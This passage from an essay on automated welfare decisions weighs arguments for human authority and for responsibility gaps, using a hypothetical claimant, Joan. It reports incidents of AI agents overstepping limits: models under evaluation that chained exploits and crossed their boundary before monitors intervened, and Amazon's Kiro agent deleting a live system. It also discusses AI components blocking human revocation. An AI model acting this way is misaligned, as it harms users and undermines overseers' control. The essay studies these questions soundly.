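This reply is strongest for the judgement of need, where claimants must disclose the most. In the mechanical version little dignity seems to be at stake, because comparing earnings with a limit involves no judgement of Joan's character. A finding of fraud does involve one, and there Tasioulas's argument is hard to answer. The agency is calling Joan dishonest, and she has good reason to want someone who can understand her reply and take responsibility for rejecting it.

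A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, links this to democracy. It argues that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. A program will never need a housing allowance or face an accusation of fraud, as the official who judges Joan may one day.

### Reasons

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, saw giving reasons as a way to show respect and to open a conversation. Tasioulas asks whether an explanation for a machine's decision exists, whether the person affected can understand it, whether it justifies the decision, and whether it actually brought the decision about.

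An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture shows why justification is a separate question. Its answers may have been mostly right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. The last question is meant to detect justifications that a person or another program writes after a decision that had a different cause.

A hand-coded program can pass all four tests in the mechanical version. "You earned 1,620 euros and the limit is 1,500" would be easy to understand, legally justify the refusal and be its actual cause. The refusal Joan's official signed does worse because a language model supplied the reasons and the official approved them without checking. The argument from reason-giving can therefore favour a transparent program over an inattentive person. It supports a human decision mainly in cases of need and fraud, if the machine cannot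 act on the reasons the law treats as relevant.

Huq replies that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when a court declines to hear an appeal, and that an algorithm's designers have already built their reasons into it. But those reasons explain why the agency has the rule, and Joan also needs to know why it applied to her and whether it should have.

### Democratic authorisation

Joan's official is unelected, so a claim about democracy must concern something other than who signs her letter. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues that experts and standards bodies now settle political questions about AI as though they were technical ones. He distinguishes "weak" from "strong" democratic control. The weak form covers the state's own systems, which must be public, follow validly enacted laws and have a supervisor independent of the executive. The strong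 form covers AI in general and lets citizens decide, for example through assemblies, whether it should be used at all in a field such as child protection.

This supports human authority over rules and over the adoption of systems, but not over single cases. If parliament sets an income limit, a program that applies it correctly may carry out parliament's decision more faithfully than officials who have their own views about who deserves help. But by leaving "undue hardship" undefined, parliament gave the judgement of need to officials. A model would transfer part of that judgement to whoever chose the training data, though parliament could knowingly approve the transfer.

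### The argument from consistency

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that human judgement varies far more than it should. They distinguish three kinds of this variation, which they call noise, and all three could occur in a benefits office. One official may refuse more claims than another (*level noise*). One may be stricter with students and another stricter with pensioners (*pattern noise*). The same official may be harsher after a bad weekend (*occasion noise*). In one study of American asylum cases, which were assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

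The book measures total error as the average squared error, which equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose officials assess hardship supplements correctly on average, but their awards vary with a standard deviation of 60 euros, while a machine always awards 40 euros too little.

| | Bias | Noise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 0 | 60 | 0² + 60² = 3,600 |
| Machine | −40 | 0 | 40² + 0² = 1,600 |

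The machine is more accurate by this measure, though it underpays everyone. Once an auditor finds the error, the agency can correct it by adding 40 euros to every award, but it has no equally simple way to make a hundred officials agree.

Auditors can also test a program in ways they cannot test a person, such as by submitting the same claim a thousand times and changing only the applicant's nationality. Each additional automated decision also usually costs less than an official's time. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that American agencies could use machine learning to decide cases within existing law. Some lawyers would go further and give people a right to demand automation where a machine does better.

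Consistency is a strong argument in the mechanical version, where any variation between officials means that someone got the law wrong, but it is weaker for decisions about need. As Tasioulas points out, a law may permit a range of outcomes, and people disagree about whether it is unfair for two similar claimants to receive different awards within that range. An official who departs from the usual award for a good reason is not adding noise.

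Sunstein also assumes that the same algorithm gives the same answer to the same case. Language models may not, because many generate text partly at random, and small changes in the wording of the input can alter the result. An agency that wants consistency from such a model has to test for it.

### A right to a better machine

Critics of automation often cite cases like that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check mixed up her records. It took a conscientious person to find the mistake. Huq takes her case seriously but rejects the usual conclusion that everyone should have a right to a human decision.

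Huq reasons that the right must be to human judgement after the machine has classified the person. A right to *some* human involvement would already be satisfied, since people design every system and choose its data. He then argues that such review may help Taylor and still make the system worse, because people whom the machine correctly refused will appeal too, and some will win.

Mistaken reversals could outnumber corrections, as with the review of drafts. The gains may also go to the wrong people. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, which sets out Huq's position, gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents winning undeserved increases in their children's grades. Measurements of how well human reviewers perform partly support this worry, though their performance depends heavily on what they can find out.

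Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which would include requirements of due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 70 of every 100 people rated at 70% turn out to have concealed income. Huq's right is broader and concerns how well the whole system works. Joan's successful appeal did not correct the matching rule for others, but she could use this right to demand that the agency test the rule on people with irregular earnings. If the test showed that most of their income gaps were back pay, the agency would have to correct the rule for all of them, including those who never appealed.

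But a calibrated system still makes mistakes. If a score of 70% is accurate, 30 of every 100 people who receive it have concealed nothing. Huq replies that an error alone does not prove that the system wronged anyone, just as criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. That is a poor answer in the mechanical version, because each person who qualifies is legally entitled to the allowance. Joan would need both a better system and a way to correct her own record, though a program might be able to handle the correction.

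Huq also sets limits that bring him closer to his opponents. He would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision involves morally charged judgements. "Undue hardship" seems to fall under both limits. A finding of deliberate fraud arguably falls under the second, because it attributes a dishonest intention to someone. Huq's right is therefore a good substitute for a human decision on the mechanical entitlement, but by his own criteria it is a doubtful one in the other two versions.

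### Rules that people and machines agree on

So far, people have set the machine's rules or reviewed its results. *Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) describes a more far-reaching form of co-regulation, in which people and AI components run an institution together under mutually agreed rules. One of its examples is a shared office where AI learns how people use the heating and lighting and proposes changes, which workers can accept or modify. The two sides may conflict, for example if an AI component turns off the heating to save energy while people are still at their desks.

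Such a system makes *operational* decisions, such as what temperature to set today, and *constitutional* decisions about the rules themselves. Pitt and colleagues require that human consent to these rules be legitimate and informed, and that people be able to withdraw it at will. Participation should also be meaningful, with people contributing something and receiving a benefit in return.

The partnership is less equal than "mutually agreed" suggests. Pitt and colleagues hold that AI has no will of its own, and that human values take priority so long as AI systems are not persons. They also support the right to a human decision. Their proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it in a working institution.

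Whether revocability amounts to final human authority depends on what people can revoke and what happens when they do. If Joan can withdraw only by giving up the allowance, she can leave but has no power to settle her claim. Her consent is also hardly voluntary when she needs the money for rent. She would have more power if she could withdraw from the automated process alone and have an official decide her claim under the same law. She could then choose who decides, and the official would have the final say on the claim.

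Collective revocation comes closer to final authority. If people can end the arrangement whenever they choose, and the AI components cannot block them, people have the last word on whether the system continues, but not necessarily on each rule. If the components could veto amendments, people would have to choose between accepting a rule they disliked and closing the whole system. Because Pitt and colleagues expect such systems to change their own rules, the components must also be unable to amend the power to revoke.

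Revoking a system must also be possible in practice. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes how Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers had still lost skills and their work remained automated. A legislature that abolishes a system may find that nobody is left who can do the job without it.

### A case, a rule or the whole system

The arguments support human authority at different levels.

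| Argument | Last word on a case | Last word on the rule | Last word on using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Yes, where the law leaves open which facts matter | Only that the rule must allow exceptions | Only where no rule could allow enough exceptions |
| Dignity | Yes, above all for accusations | Little support | Yes, if the system would replace a decision that a person should make |
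| Reason-giving | Only if the machine cannot act on the legally relevant reasons | Yes, someone must be able to justify the rule | Little support |
| Democratic authorisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency and calibration | Mostly against it | Yes, because people must define an error | Yes, because people must decide which errors are acceptable |
| Revocable consent | Only if withdrawing leads to a human decision | Yes, if people alone can amend the rule | Yes, if people can still manage without the system |

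The consistency argument supports more human authority than its defenders usually emphasise. Nobody can measure how accurately a machine assesses hardship until someone has decided what counts as hardship. An agency might use the awards of experienced officials as the standard, but it would still be choosing whose judgement to rely on, and the machine's accuracy cannot justify that choice.

The case for human authority over rules and over the use of systems is therefore good in all three versions of Joan's claim. The case for a human decision on each claim is weak for the mechanical entitlement, provided Joan can get a wrong record corrected. It is much stronger for undue hardship, although officials would need guidance to keep their awards reasonably consistent. Binns also warns that people may have unequal access to human judgement. If only claimants who know how to ask for an official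 get one, the rest will have to accept the model's assessment of hardship.

In the fraud version, authority at one level can conflict with a claim at another. A parliament could openly vote to let a program make final findings of fraud, with every safeguard that Bogiatzis-Gibbons recommends. The program would then have democratic authority. Joan could still object that she was owed an answerable human judge before the state called her dishonest, and her objection would stand however large the majority was.

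## Whether autonomous systems leave no one accountable

Suppose a program wrongly finds Joan Pruitt guilty of fraud. Joan will want to know who is responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that in some cases of this kind it would be unfair to blame anyone.

### Control, foresight and the learning machine

Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. Someone who burns a house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

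A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this arrangement because its manual cannot describe behaviour it has not yet learned. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that the system's performance will approach the optimum in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The maker also cannot simply remove such errors, because the system learns by making them.

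The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over the machine and could foresee what it would do.
2. With some learning machines, no maker, programmer or operator has enough control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for what these machines do.

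Matthias does not defend premise 3, though the conclusion needs it. He does think that a human supervisor often cannot restore control, because the machine knows more than the supervisor or acts too fast. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, for example, is useful because no pathologist is there to check it. He also thinks societies will not give up such machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

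Premise 2 is false for the matching program behind Joan's original refusal, because a programmer wrote the single-month check and could have foreseen the problem with back pay. The premise is more plausible for an AI agent that misreads one payslip in a way nobody can reproduce.

The conclusion is also broader than premise 1 can support. Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the premise is convincing mainly for blame. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for an attack even if the owner was not at fault. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on blame either.

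### Replies to the argument

Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, while some philosophers think it is the main one. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone answers for an autonomous machine depends on the arrangements people make, and Johannes Himmelreich made a related case about military robots in 2019. On this view, people can answer for deploying a machine they cannot predict, so the control and foresight in premise 2 should concern the decision to deploy it rather than each of its actions. A manager cannot foresee which claims an agent will get wrong, but tests can show roughly how many. If the agent wrongly refuses 2 claims in 1,000 and the agency handles 50,000 a year, the manager can expect about 100 wrongful refusals a year.

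Matthias thought such statistics did not help to assign responsibility, because they cannot rule out an individual error. He seems to dismiss them too soon, since anyone who knowingly exposes others to a risk owes them a justification. But a defender of the gap could make a better case by supposing that officials used to make 300 such errors a year, and that the manager tested the agent thoroughly and made appeals easy. The manager could then justify using the agent, and nobody would have been careless. Joan would have nobody to blame for her own refusal when the agent misread her payslip, whereas she could have blamed an inattentive official for the same mistake.

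Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that even then there is no gap in responsibility. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises the argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility to a human, premise 2 is false. If they cannot, nobody is a proper target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one. Tigard thinks existing practices are enough, because people can take measures against designers or users afterwards, or correct the machine.

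The second half of the dilemma is hard to accept when an institution created the situation, because an agency could remove every official whom a claimant might blame and then tell claimants that it was a mistake to look for one. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects on practical grounds that measures against designers are difficult to match to the harm a network caused, because neural networks are so opaque, and that debugging a network does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

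Tigard replies that people often cannot give adequate reasons for their decisions either. *Find the Gap* agrees that humans routinely have gaps in knowledge and control, but argues that the problem is that a machine has nothing to fear from being called to account, and the people around it rarely have roles in which those they harm can demand answers from them. This explains more convincingly what Joan lacks, but it makes the cause partly organisational, so an agency could do something about it.

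A few philosophers reject premise 3. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* does so, and Danaher reports Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems might bear responsibility much as organisations do. But an organisation has money and a director who can appear before a tribunal. Unless the law gave an AI system something comparable, blaming it would not help Joan.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. His example is an engineer who releases an unpredictable vehicle without trying to identify the risks. If it injures someone, the engineer is to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took due care and nobody meant harm, so they give people no incentive to be careless. Königs also thinks it may be fair to make people pay for damage they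 are not to blame for. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for their systems even when they are not blameworthy.

The best answer to Königs is that blame deters carelessness only if others can detect the carelessness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame will do less to prevent harm. If nobody can tell whether more testing would have caught an error, a careless agency can offer the same excuse as a careful one. A duty to document tests would reduce this problem, but Königs's reassurance would then depend on someone imposing and enforcing that duty. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects instead that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. Königs anticipated this objection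 and would reply that there are no gaps under that definition.

### Can accountability stay behind when the work moves?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that an AI agent may act too fast for anyone to control it in real time, but holds that accountability "does not migrate" to the machine, because people set the agent's objective, permissions and boundaries, and only people take part in the practice of giving reasons and judging them. Fenoglio applies this to an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which AI models under evaluation pursued a narrow benchmark goal by combining software exploits in ways nobody had foreseen, and crossed their intended boundary before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio considers this a failure of human design for which human institutions had to answer.

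This reply keeps premise 3 but rejects the link between real-time control and accountability in premise 1. It is a good answer to a company that tries to blame its own software. However, even if accountability cannot pass to a machine, there may be no particular person who has it. The manager who configured the permissions may have left, and the agency may never have given the duty to a successor. Fenoglio's argument establishes where accountability belongs, but not whether anyone will have to explain the decision.

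*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) identifies another weakness, which is that the prospect of a later investigation and repairs does not influence an AI system's choices. A scientist who runs an expensive simulation takes care partly because a mistake could affect the scientist's own future. When an AI system runs it, the people who deployed the system may still feel that pressure, but they do not choose each step. People may therefore remain accountable after delegating the work, but their accountability may prevent fewer errors than before.

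Better evidence about machines is unlikely to end these disputes. Oimann and Tollon (2024) connect them to an old disagreement about whether social practices make people responsible or should follow prior facts about who is responsible. If social practices make people responsible, a legislature could close much of the responsibility gap by changing those practices. If the practices should follow prior facts, a new law might secure compensation for Joan without making it fair to blame anyone.

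### Problems older than learning machines

In 1980, long before agencies used AI, the political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed the problem of many hands in government. He preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed, one of the solutions Bovens later listed, and asked whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. This is fairer to the official in Joan's case, but it requires a great deal of information about who knew what.

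In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. All four could occur at Joan's agency.

| Barrier | How it works | At Joan's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people or firms each contribute a part | A manager set the threshold, a contractor wrote the rule and an official signed |
| Bugs | People treat software errors as an unavoidable hazard | The contractor calls the single-month check a glitch |
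| Blaming the computer | People present the machine as the one that acted | An official tells Joan that the system refused her |
| Ownership without liability | A firm claims rights in its software but disclaims responsibility for the effects | The licence protects the model as a trade secret and excludes damages for wrong scores |

None of these barriers requires a machine that learns or acts without approval, so an agency could face all of them with software from the 1990s. Matthias's point that learning systems must make errors resembles the second barrier. If errors are unavoidable, the agency has no excuse for failing to prepare for them.

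Nissenbaum cared about whether someone is answerable, not only about who pays. People often miss this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

### Four gaps and two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think that "the responsibility gap" covers several problems. They distinguish four.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in Joan's case |
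|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An agent misreads a payslip although everyone took due care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The official cannot explain why a score of 71 mattered |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their actions to a public forum | A contractor chose what the model predicts, and parliament cannot easily question the contractor |
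| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The developers measure speed and never check how the model treats irregular earnings |

Matthias's argument concerns only the first gap. The third gap is closest to the claim that automation removes accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it to a shift of discretion towards IT experts and data analysts, who often work for private companies. They add that systems that do not learn can also cause gaps. An explainable model might help the official in the second row without giving parliament any power over the contractor. Under strict liability, Joan could be compensated without the developers becoming more careful about late wages, although the expense might make them more careful.

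To address all four gaps together, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci turn to *meaningful human control*, which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had defined by two conditions in 2018:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: people can trace the outcome back to at least one human who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

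Neither condition requires a person to approve each step, so a system with high operational autonomy could meet both. Joan's agency met neither. Its system did not respond to late wages, although they were a relevant fact. Nobody had all the understanding that tracing requires. The programmer understood the single-month check but perhaps not the benefit law, while the official knew the law but not the check.

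Tracking depends heavily on which reasons count as relevant. Robodebt responded well to the reasons of officials who wanted savings, but it was unlawful. A public agency must therefore take the relevant reasons from the law and from what it owes claimants, not just from whoever commissioned the system. The two conditions also set no threshold for how much understanding is enough, so an agency could claim to meet the tracing condition by sending one manager on a short course.

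### Blame without control

An agency worried about a responsibility gap can also hold the wrong person accountable. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of someone who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

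Military systems provide an early example of conditions that can leave no one accountable. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes operators of the Patriot missile system who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often wrong. They also lacked training for so complex a system. These operators had a formal veto but little chance of using it well.

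Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply Elish's idea to an incident at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a tool for tracking cloud costs, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. That overstates the case, because narrower permissions would have prevented it, as their own recommendations imply. But they also report that Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, and had never extended this rule to agents. Blaming only the engineer leaves out whoever was responsible for the rule.

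A legal duty to name a responsible human can create the same problem. Suppose a new law requires agencies to name the official responsible for each refusal. Joan's agency complies by printing the name of whoever approved the draft, and it installs a faster drafting model the same month.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts each official must clear in three hours | 40 | 120 |
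| Average time for each draft | 4.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Who sets the threshold and the workload | The manager | The manager |
| Who answers for a wrongful refusal | The manager | The named official |

The agency has obeyed the law, and every letter has a person's name on it. But the official now has a third as much time as before to find an error and takes all of the blame for missing one. The manager has the same power as before but no longer has to answer for how it is used. A rule that named the person who set the workload, as well as the person who signed, would make it harder for managers to avoid accountability in this way.

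Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, warn companies against using employees as "liability buffers". In their view, an organisation that expects someone to review an agent's output must provide time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject it. Otherwise the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". They have not tested their proposed framework, but an inspector could check for the conditions it lists as well as for a named reviewer.

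Technical registers of ownership have a similar limitation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that bind each agent to an accountable human owner and record what the owner has authorised. In one example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two specified times. Such a record would make it much easier to identify who delegated a task, but it could not show whether Alice was free to refuse or had any practical way to supervise the trades.

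### A test with four combinations

A 1979 IBM training manual, quoted in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), stated that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. The premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow if people can answer for the computer's decisions. Varying autonomy and accountability separately helps test whether they can. Here, accountability is present if an actor must explain the decision, a forum can judge it and the affected person can get a remedy. The remedy is not part of Bovens's definition, but it is usually what someone like Joan needs most.

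| | Accountability present | Accountability missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | A caseworker refuses a claim by hand and gives reasons, and a tribunal can replace the decision | Dutch officials stopped some 300 families' childcare benefits without individual evidence, and the families waited years for redress |
| **High autonomy** | Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice that no employee had approved, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay | Michigan's program made fraud findings without staff, and many people learned of them after the time for appeal had passed |

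In the Air Canada case, a customer named Jake Moffatt followed the chatbot's advice about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars. It held the airline liable for all the information on its website, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary web page.

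One such case is enough to refute the claim that operational autonomy *entails* a loss of human accountability. The Dutch case shows that accountability can also fail when people make the decisions. But the table does not show how common each combination is, and high autonomy may still make the bottom-right one more likely.

The chatbot is also an easy case because, as Medsker and Virmani point out, the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a competent forum existed. A refusal by an AI agent might meet most of these conditions, but a slow pattern of disadvantage across thousands of claims would not. Burke, a British civil servant, thinks there may be no single decision to challenge in such patterns, and that accountability becomes "structural rather than personal". An audit office or a parliamentary committee would then suit these cases better than a tribunal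 that hears one appeal at a time.

### What the inference still needs

To get from autonomy to lost accountability, an argument has to show that autonomy removes the actor, the explanation, the forum or the remedy. Each route needs a further premise:

1. Nobody has to answer for a step they did not approve.
2. Those who have to answer cannot find out what the system did or why people set it up that way.
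3. No forum can question the people who do know.
4. No remedy is available unless someone was at fault.

Autonomy alone does not remove accountability, because the law can require complete logs, testimony from developers, compensation without proof of fault, and a director who answers for the system. But all four safeguards can fail when an agency rents its agents from an outside firm.

Suppose Joan's agency uses an agent that runs on a foreign company's servers, and the agent makes a mistake. The agency blames the company's model, and the company says that the agency chose to use it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want the organisation that deploys an agent to be responsible. The agency must therefore answer for the mistake, so the first premise is false. But the paper also reports practitioners' concern that deployers may be unable to oversee every agent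 and its decisions.

The second premise becomes true if the company keeps the detailed logs or changes the model without telling the agency. The agency's representative could then appear before the tribunal willing to cooperate but knowing only that the agent refused the claim. Loi and Spielkamp argue that if the public can demand answers from an administration but not from the developer whose goals shaped its software, answerability is only formal. The tribunal might want to question the developer directly. If it has power only over the agency, or only within its own country, the third premise is true as well.

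The fourth depends on the contract and the law of damages. The company's licence may exclude liability, which is Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, and the law lets Joan claim from the agency only if an official was careless. The European Union proposed a directive to adapt civil liability rules to AI but withdrew it in 2025.

Accountability is harder to establish when agents from different organisations interact. If the benefits agent asks Joan's employer about her wages, the employer's agent may reply, and the refusal may result from a miscommunication between the two. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers. It adds that current systems lack reliable ways to establish who an agent is and whom it acts for. Even a tribunal with wide powers might therefore not know whom to summon.

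An agency can deal with many of these problems before it signs a contract. It can require the supplier to deliver logs as the agent works, announce changes to the model in time for new tests, and give evidence to tribunals. It can also promise to pay wronged claimants and then recover the money from the supplier. None of these terms reduces the agent's operational autonomy. A small city may not be able to get these terms from a very large supplier, but it can still decide not to let the agent refuse claims.
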